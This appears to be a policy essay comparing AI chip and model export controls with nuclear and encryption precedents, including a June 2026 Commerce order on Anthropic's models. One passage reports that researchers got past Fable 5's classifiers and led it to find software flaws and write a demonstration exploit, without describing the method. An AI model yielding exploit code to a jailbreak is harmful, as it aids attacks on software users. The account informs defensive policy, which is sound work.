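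By July 2026 the government had received 78 applications to the programme, three times as many as officials had expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups in November. By then the government had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for super intelligence. American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", and the sellers get faster export reviews. A further phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering the whole stack.

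This last change brings the programme closer to ordinary export promotion. Winter-Levy and Tawil had already warned in June, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), against approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. If a buyer would have chosen Nvidia without help, the subsidy adds no influence.

In June 2025, David Sacks said that if American technology made up 80 percent of the world's compute in five years, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. In the same speech, he said that the United States did not want its advanced chips going to adversaries. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reported that a month later he said the country should keep its best chips from China but still compete there for Huawei's customers. In Fox Business' *Trump's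 top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he sees "good arguments" for withholding leading-edge chips from China, but predicts that the United States will regret restricting sales to the rest of the world.

The two policies now operate side by side. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal to allow tens of billions of dollars of chip exports to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Chinese companies often get round the export controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and the same month the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires exporters to get permission to supply foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other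 countries. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies can avoid the licence requirement for these five countries if they report what they do.

Together these amount to an offer of supply with conditions, which is also what the United States offered with reactors.

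### How hard is it to leave Nvidia?

Patel objected that other American companies had sold excellent products in China without locking in customers. He cited Tesla's electric cars and Apple's phones, and said Chinese companies now dominate both markets. Huang answered, "We are not a car." He argued that a driver can change brands in a day, while software written for one kind of chip takes a lot of work to move. He pointed to the x86 processors used in most PCs, which have remained in wide use for decades because so much software depends on them.

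He is right that cars are a poor test. Microsoft Windows is a better one, and it supports his argument. The Chinese government has promoted domestic replacements for more than twenty years, yet most desktop computers in China still run Windows. But his telecoms example weakens his argument. Foreign companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Alcatel sold network equipment in China through the 1990s and 2000s, and Huawei still overtook them. Of the big American makers, Lucent had merged with a foreign rival and Motorola had sold its network business to one by 2011, before Washington imposed its main restrictions on Huawei.

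Patel also observed that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work and that buyers in the Middle East or the global south want something that works out of the box. Both points are reasonable because they concern different customers. By Patel's figure, 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from five giant cloud companies, which can pay engineers to rewrite their software, while a small university can't. Lock-in is therefore weakest among the companies that train the most powerful models, and the main Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are large enough to switch.

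Neither man quantified the difficulty of switching, but DeepSeek's experience gives some idea. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia after repeated failures. DeepSeek had published several of its basic software tools for Nvidia chips in February 2025. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, by Shan and the chip analyst Dylan Patel (2026), it released versions for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September 2026. DeepSeek is one of China's most capable AI companies and had a strong motive to switch, yet the Huawei versions took about 19 months to follow. Part of that delay may reflect its priorities rather than the difficulty of the work.

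The next company to switch should find it easier. On 1 December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve a current model, V4.1 Flash, to customers on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An analyst quoted in Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) said that most such software had been tuned for CUDA, so users of Chinese chips had to spend a long time adapting it. Chu writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese successes, but the analyst's explanation matches Huang's own account of why people stay with CUDA.

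Running a finished model is easier than training one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) found in June that Chinese chips were running models well but still struggling to train them. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its V5 model in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. If that happens, the outcome Huang called horrible will have occurred within about two years of his warning.

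Nvidia has already lost much of its market share in China. Huang said in October 2025 that it had gone from 95 percent to zero. The research firm IDC puts it higher, at 34 percent for the first half of 2026 against Huawei's 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. It adds that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted.

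Nvidia therefore lost about 530,000 units, and Huawei gained about half that number. Huang's claim that Huawei would fill the gap is partly right, at least in units, and smaller Chinese makers filled some of the rest. American export controls were only part of the cause, because Beijing held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 when Washington agreed to license the sales. A government that has decided not to rely on a foreign supplier can refuse even a better product, which is a serious difficulty for any plan to keep China dependent on American chips.

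Patel asked Huang how Nvidia's chips could be so good that China would choose them if China would do just as well without them. Huang said there was no contradiction, since people who can't get the best product take the next best. That is true, but his argument also needs the gap between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's to be big enough to keep Chinese customers and too small to matter militarily. If Huawei's chips are much worse, selling Nvidia's gives China a large gain in capability. If they are nearly as good, Chinese buyers can leave Nvidia whenever their government tells them to. The gap looks big for now, since Huawei's total output this year is equivalent to only a few percent of Nvidia's.

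Huang has also been inconsistent about how much is at stake. In April he predicted that China's standards and tech stack would become superior to America's if Nvidia had to give up the Chinese market. In July, while defending Chinese open models, he told Axios there was "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road.

### How American reactors became the standard

President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in a December 1953 speech to the United Nations, which gave the Atoms for Peace policy its name. Until then, American law had forbidden giving nuclear secrets even to Britain, which had helped build the first bombs. Congress relaxed the law in 1954. The government then signed agreements with dozens of countries, trained their scientists, and supplied fuel and small research reactors in return for promises of peaceful use. It hoped to win friends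 in the Cold War and gain some influence over programmes that other countries might have started anyway. The speech also led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957.

American companies later sold full-size power plants, nearly all of them light-water reactors. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, which makes the neutrons more likely to split uranium-235. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched. British and French engineers had designed gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and Canadians used heavy water, a rare form of water that absorbs very few neutrons. Both designs could run on natural uranium. For years the United States was nearly the only country selling enriched fuel outside the communist world, so a customer who chose a light-water reactor was also choosing an American fuel supplier.

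In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan explains how light-water reactors came to dominate the market even though many experts thought them inferior. The US Navy had chosen the design for submarines and paid to develop it, which gave it a long head start. The American government then subsidised it abroad, offering cheap loans and fuel guarantees for American-designed plants under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community. At home, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Builders learned from each new plant, and each one reassured the next customer. By the time rival designs were ready to compete, light water was too far ahead. France dropped its gas-cooled design in 1969 and began building light-water reactors under licence from Westinghouse.

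More than four in five of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors. This is good evidence for Huang's general claim that an early lead and subsidised exports can establish a standard. The US Export-Import Bank, which lent foreign buyers money for American reactors, is also among the agencies meant to help with AI exports, according to a White House plan quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*.

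The Americans were much less successful at keeping customers. France's reactor company learned from Westinghouse, ended its licence in 1981 and sold reactors to other countries. South Korea also learned from American designs, and in 2009 it beat an American-Japanese bid to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Russia, which had developed its own light-water design, is now the leading exporter. Westinghouse was sold to British and then Japanese owners and went bankrupt in 2017.

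The standard retained some influence. In 2022 Westinghouse sued its South Korean competitors, arguing that their reactor contained its technology and that they needed American permission to export it. The companies settled in January 2025. A decades-old American licence could still complicate a sale between two other countries, even though it could no longer guarantee that an American company would win the contract.

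### India's test and the suppliers' cartel

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water and trained many Indian nuclear scientists. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the 1956 deal predated the IAEA and did not provide for inspections. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise.

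The test embarrassed the exporters into working together. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France (which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty), began meeting in London in 1975 and published common rules in 1978. Members of the group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed to ask for safeguards on listed exports and to be careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce bomb material directly. The group acted as a cartel that set conditions of sale rather than prices, so that a buyer could not simply play one supplier off against another.

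The United States set stricter export conditions than its competitors and lost business. In the early 1970s Westinghouse hoped to sell Brazil a series of reactors. Brazil also wanted enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the US government would not allow, so in 1975 Brazil made a deal with West Germany that included both. In 1978 Congress required most buyers of American reactors and fuel to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. India refused, even though two American-built reactors at Tarapur needed American fuel. France agreed in 1982 to supply the fuel instead.

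These cases support Huang's complaint that restrictions can hand a market to somebody else. But restrictions don't fully explain America's lost reactor sales. European manufacturers had learned to build light-water reactors by then. In 1974 the US government also stopped taking new orders for enriched fuel because its plants were fully booked, which encouraged customers to look elsewhere. By the end of the decade, reactor orders were falling almost everywhere as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Brazil completed only one of the eight German reactors it had planned.

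The United States lost the most when it set reactor export rules alone. The rules it shared with other supplier countries were weaker than its own, but customers had fewer ways to avoid them. Chip controls are also easier to avoid when one country imposes them alone, which is why Bonnie Jenkins worries about keeping allies' support.

### Does civil help spread the bomb?

The Indian case shows that civil cooperation can help a country build a bomb, but not how often it does. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tried to measure this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The help trains people and supplies equipment, which makes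 a bomb cheaper and quicker to build if a leader later feels threatened.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller reached the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that power programmes add technical ability, but argues that their political effects work against building a bomb. The programmes attract attention from inspectors and intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons project easier to spot. They also give a country more to lose, since foreign suppliers can cut off its fuel and equipment.

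The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, which can cover anything from training courses to research reactors, while Miller looks at countries that were running or building power plants. A large power plant makes a country dependent on others for electricity for decades, whereas a small research reactor with no inspections, like India's, gives it plutonium and experience without that dependence.

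Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can change the result of either study. In both, the causation may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb may seek civil nuclear help for that reason. Fuhrmann controls for other likely causes, such as military disputes, but nobody can fully measure a government's secret intentions.

Matthew Kroenig argues in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the type of help matters most. He found that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, such as a bomb design, a large amount of bomb material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. This plausibly reconciles the other two. Suppliers came to follow roughly the same distinction, and would sell a power reactor to many countries but a reprocessing plant to very few.

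### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, bases a proposal on the reactor precedent. He wants the United States and its allies, who control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, to form a club with three commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate, including through controls on AI hardware, so that countries outside the club could not undercut the other two commitments.

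The proposal specifies what countries without the technology would get, which most nuclear templates for AI do not. Eisenhower offered the benefits of reactor technology in 1953, but the suppliers did not agree on conditions until after India's test. O'Keefe would offer the benefits and set the conditions from the start.

Current American policy resembles only part of this. The United States is offering the technology and trying to stop it from leaking to China, but it sells the technology for profit, and the order behind the programme openly aims at American "technological dominance". *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that even the restrictions mainly protect America's economic position. Even if that is wrong, a foreign government might reasonably take the American offer and keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. O'Keefe's club would look fairer if the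 members also accepted limits on their own AI companies.

O'Keefe's proposal depends on the club keeping its hold on the supply of chips, as the early suppliers did with enriched fuel. It also has to deal with the Indian problem. Members can share benefits without sharing chips. If a hospital abroad needs a model to read its scans, they can run the model in their own data centres and sell or donate the service. This gives away less capability, but it leaves the hospital more dependent, and some governments will refuse it for that reason. India similarly built most of its nuclear power programme around heavy-water reactors, which need no enriched fuel, because it did not want to rely on foreign fuel.

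### Customers and rivals

Atoms for Peace sent reactors to allies and nonaligned countries, but not to the Soviet Union. It is therefore a precedent for selling chips to Qatar or Brazil, and only a weak one for selling them to China. The closest nuclear parallel to Huang's proposal is Westinghouse's 2007 agreement to supply China with four of its new AP1000 reactors and transfer the technology. Chinese engineers developed a larger version, and China now builds most of its reactors to Chinese designs. The sale earned Westinghouse money and spread its design, but it didn't keep China as a customer for long. This outcome is much closer to Patel's Tesla story than to Huang's account of CUDA.

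Reactor exports gave the United States the most influence when the customer needed something from it every year. In 1975 South Korea was planning to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to hold up financing for a South Korean power reactor, along with other cooperation, and South Korea cancelled the purchase early the next year. In 1988 Taiwan, which depended on American fuel for its power stations, shut down a research reactor under American pressure because the reactor could have made plutonium for a bomb. Even a determined customer can take a long time to switch suppliers. Ukraine first tested American fuel in one of its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005, and it was still buying some Russian fuel when Russia invaded in 2022.

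Unlike a reactor that relies on its supplier for fuel, a data centre can run for years without American help once it has its chips and a working copy of the software. Washington's remaining leverage is over repairs, updates and the next generation of chips. That leverage still matters because chips age much faster than reactors and the owner will soon want better ones. But faster replacement also lets the owner choose a supplier again every few years, whereas a reactor may run for sixty. Renting out compute creates a dependence more like the need for fuel, since the provider can cut off a customer the same day.

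Chips also give their owner a dangerous capability more directly than power reactors do. To make a bomb, a reactor's owner has to remove the spent fuel and separate the plutonium in another plant, and inspectors watch for both steps. A company can switch its chips from a harmless model to a dangerous one without needing another facility. By Kroenig's distinction, a large shipment of advanced chips is closer to an enrichment plant than to a power reactor.

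The reactor history supports Huang on standards and Patel on capability. Subsidised exports made an American design the world's standard reactor and gave Washington influence over countries that depended on its fuel. They also helped India develop a bomb, and many of the customers became competitors. On this evidence, the case for exporting is stronger for countries that have few alternatives and will accept inspections or rented access. Lock-in is a much weaker reason to sell to China, which can already make a substitute, though not yet enough of it, and whose government is determined to use it.

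## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Governments have decades of practice in licensing exports of equipment such as chips and reactors. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the same export law to two finished AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A company could break this order without shipping anything abroad, by letting a foreigner type a question into either model.

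Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of these safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and for one flaw it wrote code demonstrating an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers' report reached the government.

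At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy that Bloomberg had seen. The order applied to customers in allied countries, foreign students in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

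Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, writing that the company's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The news site Noqta (2026) reports that his letter allowed the controls to return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had promised to let the government test its strongest models before release, to report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) quickly, and to set aside staff and compute for joint research.

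### What officials said

Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick justified the order by the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He did not explain what those services would do with them. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) presents the order as a response to a broader claim, CIA Director John Ratcliffe's public comparison of advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Ratcliffe did make that comparison, but the OECD page is weak evidence that it prompted the order, because the page is an automated summary of news coverage dated more than two weeks later.

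The talk of weapons came mostly from commentators. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes this and other reactions. Girnus has a point, because Anthropic had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and in January Amodei had compared chip sales with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If chips are dangerous because of the models they can produce, it is hard to object in principle to a government restricting the models. Anthropic objected to the evidence and procedure.

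Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while barring people in Britain from the best American models. This combination is strange if the worry is Chinese military intelligence, since Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners.

### How answering a question can be an export

The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. With an "is informed" letter, the department can instead privately tell a single company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction.

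The tool is therefore connected to nuclear policy, but Lutnick instead cited a provision on military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department could restrict the models without arguing that software is a weapon of mass destruction.

American export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If an Indian engineer at a company in Texas studies controlled design documents, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, because the engineer now has the knowledge. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents. It covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and it is far from obvious that a model's answer releases either.

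Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not an export. A user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access it is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with much work.

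Commerce's best reply is probably that Chinese companies could copy the models' abilities by training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, which the rules tolerate. The comparison is fair for a user who asks a few questions but weaker for a rival laboratory that collects millions of answers. Even then, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to limit bulk use without barring every foreigner.

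The law firm Mayer Brown adds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. The department's November rule on rented chips is legally safer because it requires a licence to ship the chips to a foreign data centre, which is clearly an export.

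The order was also much broader than the reason for it. The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for the worldwide scope.

In a letter on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide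 whether access is an export.

### The abandoned rule on weights

Sending a copy of the weights abroad is much more clearly an export, because the recipient then has the whole model. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of some closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule exempted open-weight models, which foreigners could already download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Its scope would therefore have narrowed as open models improved.

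In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the department had no working entry for AI models on its control list when it wanted one in June 2026, so it used a private letter instead. The abandoned rule would have been public and applied to all developers, and it did not cover people who only used a model online.

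### Atomic secrets

The strictest American precedent for controlling knowledge is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. Its "Restricted Data" category covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. This information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone therefore possesses Restricted Data, even without having seen a government document.

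In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, tested this when it planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the article while the case continued. That September, with an appeal under way, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out similar ideas. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the government may suppress a private citizen's idea.

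Anthropic's defence of Fable resembles the end of that case. The company tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them, and every model it tried could write the demonstration attack. If that is right, the order did not keep foreigners from anything the Amazon researchers had found. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the tests covered only the reported technique. Someone who defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have had the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic called better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

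### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996, American law listed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Companies that wanted to sell web browsers abroad had to weaken the browsers' encryption. Netscape's international version used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same search on the American version's 128-bit keys would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

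Criminals and foreign governments could get strong encryption instead of buying the weak version. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then closed the case without charges. The export rules did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters later took its source code to Europe on paper and scanned it into a computer there. Foreign companies also wrote their own strong encryption products, and some American judges began to treat source code as protected speech.

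President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's ordinary control list in late 1996. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export most retail products after a single review, and let people export published source code if they notified the government. Girnus cites this history as a failed attempt to control software. The controls didn't stop strong encryption from spreading, but they kept encryption weak in widely used products for years, which mattered to spies who wanted to read ordinary traffic.

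### Which precedent fits

Whether secrecy can work for weights depends on whether anyone has published them. A few companies hold the weights of the best closed models on their own servers, so secrecy can still work, as it often did in the weapons laboratories, and a theft would do lasting damage. But the "born secret" rule depends on officials recognising the subject. They can see that a drawing of a hydrogen bomb is about hydrogen bombs, but they can't tell what a file of weights can do until somebody runs and tests it. The 2025 rule used training compute as a substitute for such tests, but developers need less compute every year to reach the same ability. Once weights are public, encryption is clearly the better precedent. The 2000 and 2025 rules both largely left software uncontrolled if anyone could already download it.

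Neither precedent fits access over the internet well. The encryption rules covered copies of a program, and a Fable user never gets a copy of the model. Atomic secrecy would apply to the model's answers instead. If a model explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, the explanation would probably be Restricted Data regardless of who or what wrote it. The Harvard essay discusses a similar theory for export law, raised by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers.

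Controlling the model's answers is also more practical than restricting access by nationality. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The classifier applies equally to all users, whereas a nationality rule does nothing about an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service can probably get around it by using an American's account.

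The atomic precedent is mostly a warning for allied users. After the 1946 act cut Britain off from American weapons information, the British tested their own bomb in 1952, and the two countries agreed to share such information again in 1958. The June order repeated the cutoff on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order as written barred its British staff from the model. Axios reported that losing access had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

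The encryption rules eventually handled allies and trusted customers better. In 1997 the government let Netscape and Microsoft export browsers that switched to strong encryption only when connected to approved banks. Lutnick's list of 26 June similarly gave approved organisations access to Mythos 5. In October 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most licence requirements for encryption going to the European Union and eight other countries. A similar exemption in June would have let allied defenders keep a tool they were using to repair software.

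### Public release

Two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to publicly releasing a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability" (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

The closest nuclear counterpart is probably the 1955 Geneva conference that followed Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, where governments published a large amount of formerly secret reactor science, including methods for separating plutonium. The essay is right about the word "usable", because readers of those papers still needed a reactor and a chemical plant to use them, whereas a Fable user needs only an internet connection.

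Only some released models are "improvable". Fable's users could not alter its weights, and Anthropic withdrew the model in a single evening, which no publisher could do with a printed bomb design. Users can modify open-weight models, however. One of these, Kimi K3, performed similarly to Fable on benchmarks, according to Francis (2026). It came out about a week after Fable's return, and the Commerce Department could not recall the copies with a letter. Nuclear history has no close parallel, but the encryption software PGP spread in the same way. The *Foreign Affairs* argument is therefore a good reason to look to a different precedent for open models, but a weaker reason for governments to leave hosted models alone.

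Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is still useful when considering who decides. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries already divide the decision. The June order did little to solve this problem for AI, because it moved the decision from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary who did not need to consult other agencies.

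Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The best argument for the government is that it may have needed to act quickly. Anthropic itself had said that somebody would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. If officials believed this had happened, a months-long review would have come far too late.

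The need to act quickly justifies an emergency order, but not skipping review afterwards. Even under the Atomic Energy Act, officials who wanted to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb had to put their evidence before a judge within weeks, some of it in secret. Congress could pass a similar law for AI models that allows an immediate suspension when officials fear an attack and requires a hearing within days.

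## The Manhattan Project and mutual deterrence as models for an AI race

The June order restricted who could use Anthropic's models but left the company to build them. Some Americans want the government to run its own crash programme. In November 2024 the first recommendation in the annual list from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Three months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recalls.

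The Manhattan Project analogy compares AI developers to the wartime bomb-builders and China to Nazi Germany. It implies that the government should concentrate money and talent on developing advanced AI before China does. A second analogy, with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, concerns how the rival responds when it notices this effort.

### The case for a national project

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, leaving the outcome to competing companies would be reckless. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay that opposes racing, describes the fear among supporters of racing that losing would amount to giving Beijing control of the world order.

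A national project might also be safer than the present competition. Companies that fear losing customers to each other have a reason to release models early. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could use its lead over China for testing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI labs "remarkably lax", and the government could tighten it by vetting the staff and isolating the machines. Officials who answer to elected politicians would decide what to build and when to stop.

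The Manhattan Project is also evidence of how much a government can do quickly. Physicists started up the first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Nobody knew at first which way of making bomb material would work, so the project's managers built plants for several methods at once, which few companies would risk.

The need for money is the weakest argument for a Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the wartime project at 0.4 percent of American GDP. The same share today would be a little over $120 billion a year, and AI companies already spend more than that. The case for a state project therefore has to rest on security, coordination or authority.

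### Who owns the work

In the 1940s the US government owned the plants and the bomb material. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government could therefore decide what to do with the weapons without shareholder approval.

The commission's proposal resembled this less than its name suggests. It asked Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and to have the Pentagon give their supplies the highest priority. The companies could have kept their models.

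The federal programme that followed resembles the Manhattan Project even less. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under it, the Energy Department is to build a shared AI platform for science from federal supercomputers and data. By the end of the year, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed agreements to take part. The mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials, not to be a crash programme to build superintelligence. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the government would choose its partners first and settle who owns the results later. A commentary in the South China Morning Post concludes that the American state has gone from owner to tenant.

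The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison fails because of the difference in ownership. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that greed and debt drive today's race, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. This is a good objection to calling the present race a Manhattan Project, but a weaker objection to starting one, because it implies that a publicly owned project would be easier to stop.

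However, public ownership would not resolve Gibbons's worry about leaving such decisions to one person. The president can already order a nuclear launch alone, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that, according to polls Gibbons cites. Public ownership would give the president a second power of this kind unless Congress required someone else's consent.

### Is there a finish line?

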